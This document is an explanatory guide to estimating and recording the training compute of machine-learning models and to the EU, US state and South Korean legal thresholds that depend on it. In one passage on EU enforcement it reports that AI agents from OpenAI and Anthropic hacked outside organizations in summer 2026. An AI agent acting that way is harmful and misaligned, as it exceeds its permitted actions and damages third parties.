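# Estimating and recording the compute used by an ML training run

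## What training compute is and the two ways to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. A small research experiment may take 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 come close to 10^27. Some laws, and some AI developers' own safety rules, impose duties or require stricter review when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount. Developers therefore have to produce a figure for training compute and be able to defend it.

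### What happens during training

A modern AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. In a language model, the input is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). In the forward pass, the computer turns the tokens into numbers, then multiplies those by the parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it produces an output. In training, the output is typically a prediction of the next token, which the computer compares with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The training software uses the result to adjust the parameters, then moves on to the next batch of text, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

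The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from a research institute that tracks AI development, explains why. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so one forward and one backward pass together take about as many operations as three forward passes. Adjusting the parameters usually adds little, because developers do it once per large batch. The ratio isn't exact, since the first layer has no layer before it and may need only one of the two calculations, but Epoch AI found it a reasonable approximation in practice.

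Pre-training is the long first stage of training a large model, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this second stage at the AI company Anthropic as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Both stages use compute, but the simple formulas below suit pre-training best.

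Nearly all of this work runs on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator used for one hour.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and number formats

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. An accelerator-hour is one chip used for one hour, so the amount of arithmetic it represents depends on the chip. For example, in 2012 two Nvidia GTX 580 cards took between five and six days to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, could do the same number of operations in about 20 minutes at a realistic speed.

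The notation is easy to misread because people write "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for both the amount and the speed. For example, the AlexNet calculation in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that most people cite as "AI and Compute", includes the term "0.75 GFLOPS", which means 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. This is an amount, counted in multiply-adds rather than FLOP, but it looks like a speed of 0.75 billion operations per second.

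A multiply-add, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. OpenAI and Epoch AI count it as two FLOP, as do chip makers when they state a chip's top speed. It can also be counted as one, since chips usually carry it out as a single instruction (the "fused multiply-add"), and some profilers, the software tools that measure a program's operations, count it that way. Anyone who counts one for the model and two for the chip gets an answer wrong by a factor of two. Figures that papers report in "multadds", "MACs" or "FMAs" therefore need doubling to convert them to FLOP.

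Older work often measures compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's comparison of the unit with the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. OpenAI and Epoch AI both round the unit to 10^20 FLOP. The rounding makes little difference on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but it overstates the figure by 16%, which is too much for a run close to a legal limit.

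A multiplication counts as one FLOP in any number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16 (BF16 gives up some precision to keep the range of FP32), and FP8 uses 8. Shorter formats are less precise, but chips process them faster. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, states that Epoch AI does not adjust for precision.

The format still matters to anyone who estimates compute from hardware, because a chip has a different top speed in each, and a compute figure is much easier to interpret when the format is recorded with it. MedBERT's developers, for example, trained it for a week on one Nvidia V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits. Epoch AI reckons that this missing information alone could change the estimate fourfold. FP8 has widened the difference in speed between formats. In a reply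 to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts FP8 at usually twice the speed of BF16, and at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. On his numbers, a team that switched from BF16 to FP8 on Rubin could record over four times as many FLOP in the same chip-hours, if it kept the chips equally busy.

### The two estimates

The architecture-based estimate counts the operations that the model's design requires for the data it processed. For the transformer, the design behind most language models, this comes to roughly:

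training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the time that the chips ran by the speed at which they really worked:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The 6 in the first formula is the two FLOP in a multiply-add times three, because training on a token takes about as much work as three forward passes. "Tokens" means tokens processed, so a second pass over the same text counts again. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. In the second formula, peak speed is the chip maker's stated maximum for the number format in use, and utilization is the share of that maximum the run achieved. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

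For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.4 petaFLOP/s-days.

For the second, suppose the team trains on H100s in BF16. Nvidia rates the chip's peak speed in that format at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, each chip delivers 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Dividing 1.2 × 10^20 by that gives 84 H100-hours, or ten and a half hours on an eight-chip server. An engineer who started with 84 H100-hours from the job log would multiply them by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed and 0.4 to get 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

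The two estimates match here only because the example fixes utilization in advance. If utilization had been 30%, the job would have taken 112 H100-hours, and an engineer who still assumed 40% would have reported 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a third too much. The architecture-based estimate would not have changed. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information to do so.

Both methods come from a 2018 OpenAI analysis that charted how much computation went into well-known AI results. When a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications per training example and multiplied by the number of passes. Otherwise, it used the number of GPUs and the training time, and assumed a utilization, usually 33%. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and used both methods on some systems as a check. For AlexNet, counting operations gave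 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days and GPU time gave 0.0058. Of the five systems estimated both ways, the widest gap was for a 2016 project that searched automatically for good network designs, where counting gave 22 petaFLOP/s-days and GPU time gave 31.

Epoch AI based its 2022 guide largely on that work. The guide added a table of operation counts for common layer types, advice on what to assume when a paper leaves out the chip or number format, and suggested utilization rates of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. Epoch AI now keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, and many of its compute figures come from the same two methods.

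### From a small experiment to a frontier run

The figures for the largest models are the least certain, and their sources vary widely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays New York Times figures for OpenAI's models of 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Epoch AI, in its key findings, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half the Astra figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to backslashN, a later clarification confirmed that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

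| Training run | Year | FLOP | PetaFLOP/s-days | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 0.0054 | OpenAI |
| Original transformer | 2017 | 7 × 10^18 | 0.08 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.2 | Parekh |
| The 1-billion-parameter example | – | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.4 | worked above |
| ImageGPT-L, an image model | 2020 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 94 | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of the year | 2026 | under 10^26 | under 1.2 million | IT之家 |
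| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 12 million | Parekh |

At the speed in the worked example, a run the size of Grok 4's would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about 146 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In a separate analysis of the largest runs since 2018, it found that compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Among the terms of the hardware formula, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, training time by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Utilization contributed little, rising by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year in the 22 models that had a figure for it.

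Outsiders' estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, but after McCandlish's statement he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. Errors of that size are not unusual. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written with two colleagues at Our World in Data, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. One of those colleagues, Ritchie (2026), adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models have no estimate, and that no company has reported an exact figure for any of the leading ones. Ritchie points out that the developers know the figures because they need them for regulators.

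### Why reviewers use the number

Training compute is appealing as a measure largely because developers can estimate it before training begins. By then they have chosen the model's size and the amount of data and reserved the chips, so they can use either formula to make a forecast, whereas they can't test what the model can do until it exists. The forecast can turn out wrong if the team later extends or restarts the run. OpenAI noted in 2018 that new algorithms and better data also drive progress but are hard to track, while compute is unusually easy to quantify. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* calls on researchers to publish the figure, as something tangible on which governments and developers could base rules.

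This estimate also takes little effort. A laboratory may start hundreds of experiments in a week, far more than any safety team could read about individually. A short script can take the parameter and token counts from each experiment's settings, multiply the two together and then by six, and send only the large runs to a human reviewer. A rough estimate is enough for most runs. The 1-billion-parameter example uses about a millionth of 10^26 FLOP, so even a tenfold error would leave it far below a limit set there. But a run estimated at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would reach that limit if its actual compute were 25% higher.

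## Finding the threshold that applies and what it requires

Most legal thresholds for training compute in late 2026 are 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The European Union uses 10^23 and 10^25, while California, New York and South Korea use 10^26. At the speed in the worked example above, 1,000 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about three days. It takes 10,000 of them about a month to reach 10^25, and 100,000 about a month to reach 10^26.

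Two laws with the same compute threshold can differ in what work counts toward it and when they apply, and some laws never require the developer to record the compute used. A developer that releases a model in several places has to check the training run against each law separately.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone, wherever they are based, who develops such a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition is hard to apply to a training plan, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model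 should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Such a model would have processed about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula compute = 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission had proposed a different figure for public consultation but changed it after deciding that its examples below 10^23 FLOP, which came from academic and non-profit groups, did not represent the models the law should cover.

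The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the test because it generates neither language nor images. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is capable enough. The record therefore needs to include what the model can produce and which tasks it can do, along with the compute figure.

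The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class based on its capabilities and reach, and can change the threshold without a new law. A provider should therefore record the date it checked the rule.

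The European Commission applies its 10^23 threshold to "training compute" and its 10^25 threshold to "cumulative training compute", which also includes compute used for other work meant to raise the model's capabilities. A provider with only one total and no breakdown may not be able to tell which of the two it has.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counts compute differently should be ready to explain why.

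### When the EU estimate is due

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or within two weeks of knowing that it will, if that comes first. Developers can forecast compute before training, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts and to give notice if the estimate is over the threshold.

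The Commission wants a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model exists. Suppose a provider plans a pre-training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP and has no further plans. It doesn't have to notify anyone. Six months later, it approves a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the expected total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts with that decision, because the provider can then foresee that it will cross the threshold.

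The monitoring lasts this long because the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run. Any later work the same provider does on the model, even after release, is part of the same model, so the compute count continues even if the provider gives it a new version name.

The notification must contain the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The guidelines' annex allows an error of up to 30% in the estimate, so the second digit will often be uncertain.

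A provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a well-supported figure of 1.1 × 10^25 helps the provider's case more than a loose "over 10^25". Safety measures don't count as an argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk once the model is classified as posing systemic risk. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the company.

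### Changing someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of the modified model.

Often the second company doesn't know the first company's figure. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

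For large models, the substitute value is usually a stricter threshold than a third of the original model's training compute. If a systemic-risk model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of that is 2 × 10^25, six times the substitute value. A company planning a big modification therefore benefits from obtaining or estimating the original model's training compute, and should keep the evidence for that figure.

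The Commission chose a relative limit because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data rises with the size of the model. Under a fixed limit, a company could retrain a small model heavily without any duties, while a company making a modest change to a very large model would be subject to them. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit at present.

A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to be one, and the company must notify the Commission.

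### What EU providers must write down

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider must hold and give to the authorities on request. This documentation includes the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. If the provider doesn't know the energy use, it can estimate it from the computing resources, but any error in the compute figure then carries over into the energy figure.

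The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, turns this list into a Model Documentation Form. The provider enters the amount of computation to two significant figures and describes how it measured or estimated that amount. This information is intended for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so someone may have to explain the figure long after the engineers who produced it have left.

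The European Commission requires providers to keep the documentation current for the whole life of the model, so further training needs a new entry. Open-source models are exempt from this part of the rules if they meet the Act's conditions on licensing, published information and charging, but they lose the exemption if they are classified as having systemic risk. A developer whose open-source model's training compute is near 10^25 FLOP still needs an estimate to help determine whether the exemption applies.

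Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. But the Commission counts a finished model kept in-house as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier model", which the National Law Review describes as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in a whole-number format. Under the statute, the total includes compute for the original run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then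 given 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model. California sets no date for an estimate, but a company that wants to know its status on the first day has to forecast the total before the run. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report and protect whistleblowers. They must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most serious cases. Large frontier developers have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

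California's law doesn't require a compute figure in the transparency report. A developer could comply fully and never disclose the number, so the threshold depends on records the company keeps for itself.

Legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. However, the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

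In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended mandatory standards and independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. They also proposed giving the state power to limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators tie the testing duty to a compute threshold, developers would need a defensible forecast of a run's compute before training, because a figure calculated at release would come too late for the first tests.

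New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups the three states' laws together as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with two conditions, a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The act also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

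Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its definition of a covered model may differ from California's, so developers should check the act's text. Recording compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately is the safest approach for all three states, because the developer can then recalculate the total if a definition differs or changes.

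### South Korea and US federal rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do. Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Korean threshold includes exactly 10^26 FLOP, while the European and Californian thresholds apply only above their stated numbers, but this difference will hardly ever matter because most estimates have larger errors.

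The 10^26 figure comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) records. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a federal regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, so the state thresholds would still matter if Congress passed one.

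### Developers' own triggers

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous capabilities. The early versions used "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a run uses 10^26 FLOP to achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The laws above count only the operations performed, so a developer's internal figure for a run can be much higher than the legal one.

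OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of a model if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

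Developers have largely dropped these multiples. OpenAI left its multiple out of the April 2025 version of its policy, which ties testing to planned releases and significant gains in capability. Google DeepMind removed the sixfold rule in its 2025 revisions. In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its policy around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. A likely reason is that effective compute is hard to measure, since the result depends on which older method and which test the developer uses for comparison.

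None of these frameworks sets compute tiers for internal experiments. A company that sorts its experiments by compute has to choose the limits itself.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits shared by companies and based partly on a different measure, pre-training loss, which scores how well the raw model predicts text. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies would need a different kind of record for such limits, and the legal compute thresholds would still apply.

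### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers, with one set on the safety of the most advanced models and another on copyright and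 transparency.

It is unclear whether the questions included a request for a compute figure. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, she spoke about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organizations that summer. She listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Neither list includes training compute.

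Training compute may still have come up indirectly. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk, and to have drafted the necessary documentation. A provider can't do either without an estimate of its training compute. Bot Mutiny reports that the Office also judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the hacking incidents to be insufficient. A provider that can offer only a rounded number, with no inputs or method, will probably face further questions.

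### What McCandlish's statement means for the 10^26 threshold

Sam McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If California's SB 53 counts compute as Anthropic does, those models are not frontier models under the law, even though McCandlish said that some of them had advanced the state of the art. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because one model above 10^26 FLOP is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that McCandlish's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

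IT之家 reports that McCandlish drew the same conclusion about the law. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the summer's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it can't see their figures.

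The statement roughly indicates scale, but a regulator could not use it to classify a particular model because McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and no accounting method. The later clarification establishes that the total includes post-training, but not how Anthropic treats abandoned runs, text generated by other models, or a model that starts from an earlier one's parameters. Treating these differently could move a model across the threshold. "Below 10^26" also doesn't show which models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Commission would need the two-figure estimate and the description of the method to determine that.

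### The legal thresholds compared

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | When the developer needs the figure | What it must write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Before the model reaches the market | Compute, training time and energy use, with the method on the Code of Practice's form |
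| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Before the large pre-training run, then throughout the model's life; notification within two weeks | Compute to two significant figures and the method |
| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's training compute; if unknown, a third of 10^25 or 10^23 | The modifier becomes a provider | Before the modified model reaches the market, or earlier if systemic risk applies | Documentation of the modification |
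| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency report, incident reports; a safety framework for large developers | In practice, before training starts | No compute figure in the transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations | Safety framework and incident reports for large developers | In practice, before training starts | Safety framework |
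| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Check the definition in the act | Safety framework, incident reports; audits from 2028 | In time to establish whether the act applies | Safety framework and material for the auditor |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative, plus other conditions | Risk assessment and reduction over the system's life | In time to establish whether the duties apply | Results for the ministry |

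## Deciding which computation belongs in the total

The final training run is only part of the computation behind a model. Developers also train versions that they abandon, generate data, build helper models and test the results. Whoever calculates the total must first decide which of this work counts. When the total is near a threshold, that decision can matter more than arithmetic errors.

Four published sets of rules differ on which computation to count. The European Commission will enforce the AI Act using the rules in an annex to its 2025 guidelines. The other three sets are recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in May 2024. The 2025 report *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Alexander Erben and three other outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, builds on the Forum's advice. *Practical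 Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting a much wider range of computation.

### The Commission's two definitions

For most models, the Commission defines training compute as the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not generating training data with another model. The systemic-risk test uses a broader cumulative total, which includes any computation that has added or will add to the model's capabilities.

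Suppose a company trains a text model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP and spends another 3 × 10^22 FLOP generating private training data. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model uses the narrow definition, so the total is 8 × 10^22 FLOP and the model stays under the 10^23 threshold. Under the wide definition, the total would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The choice of definition also affects companies that modify someone else's model, because a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original poses systemic risk, its training compute is the cumulative total. This raises the threshold, so a company can do more work on the model before reaching it.

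The wider total comes from recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which covers work done before release to make the model more capable. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Because techniques change quickly, the Commission gave a general rule with examples instead of a complete list.

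If synthetic data isn't publicly accessible, the provider counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them to get the 10. The provider doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may look the same as any other public data. This exemption doesn't depend on who generated the data, so a provider that publishes its own synthetic dataset could apparently leave out the compute used to generate it.

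Computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it doesn't count either. The Commission's two examples are exploratory research that leads to better training techniques and failed data generation whose output the developer discards. A generation job that yields ten usable samples out of 100 therefore counts in full, but one whose output is all discarded doesn't count. The two jobs may look identical in the cluster's logs, so someone has to record whether the output was used.

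The Commission also excludes evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and activation recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass to save memory. Another exclusion is the training of helper models, such as the large "teacher" model that helps to train a smaller "student" in distillation, or the reward model that may score attempts in reinforcement learning. The list of exclusions does not include running these helpers, so under the general rule the teacher's forward passes for the student and the reward model's scoring seem to belong in the total.

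### Counting what enters the final model

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches, the versions that developers train and then abandon, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out activation recomputation because the repeated operations don't make the model more capable. A developer whose chips had more memory could train the same model without the repetition.

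The Forum also defines what counts as one model. If developers combine separately trained models and then train the result further, the Forum treats it as a single model and counts all the computation. A chat model and a safety filter that have never been trained together count as two models with separate totals, even if customers use them as one product. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

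The Forum has no rule for synthetic data, teacher models, reward models, evaluations or safety training. These gaps mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to an Epoch AI article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind.

*Training Compute Thresholds* turned the Forum's approach into a test with two criteria. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs for this particular model that depend on the model's current state.

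Counting the computation that generates training data can greatly increase the total. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The experts estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on that move, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. They would include the search because its results depended on how the program played at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different program.

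Computation doesn't count toward the total if it produces data that other models could use. The experts give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model that the research institute AllenAI trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. The prompts, answers and ratings could help train another model, so the experts leave out the compute used to produce them. But the developers also ran an earlier copy of the model to record how likely it was to give each answer. Those probabilities are useful only for this model, so the experts count the compute used to calculate them. That calculation and the training step together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, far less than the 4 × 10^25 FLOP of the original training.

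The experts acknowledge that leaving out reusable synthetic data conflicts with recital 111. They argue that synthetic data resembles human-written data, which takes no such compute to produce, and that an auditor would struggle to find out which model generated it. One dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. The compute needed to obtain a sample also depends on how many others the developer rejected. The Commission deals with this last problem by counting every sample, including the rejected ones, but a company that buys private synthetic data would still need a compute figure from the seller.

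The experts would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They chose 20% because estimates from the two methods of measuring compute often differ by about that much, even after averaging.

### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues argue that exclusions like the Forum's create loopholes, because developers can move work into the exempt categories. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including for creating data, training teacher models, running evaluations and training model versions it later abandons. They would even count multiplications by zero, since the hardware carries them out.

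Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is for models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the compute used to produce them is often impossible to trace and anyone else could use them too. A developer might exploit this by releasing a half-finished model and then leaving its compute out of the total. To prevent that, they suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

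They also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it. The developer would have to show in an itemized report, which an auditor could check, that the work doesn't also make the model more capable. The developer would also use this report to explain any estimates, such as the compute used to generate answers bought from another company's model.

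### The rules item by item

The Commission's column in this table shows what goes into the cumulative total. "No rule" means that the source doesn't address the item.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | *Training Compute Thresholds* | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, by implication | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | No rule | Doesn't count if reusable | Counts |
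| Public synthetic data | Doesn't count | No rule | Doesn't count if reusable | Doesn't count if free and from others |
| Rejected samples of private data | Count | No rule | Don't count if the data is reusable | Count |
| Discarded branches | Don't count if they yield only lessons for people | Don't count | Don't count | Count |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | No separate rule | Don't count | Count if part of the project |
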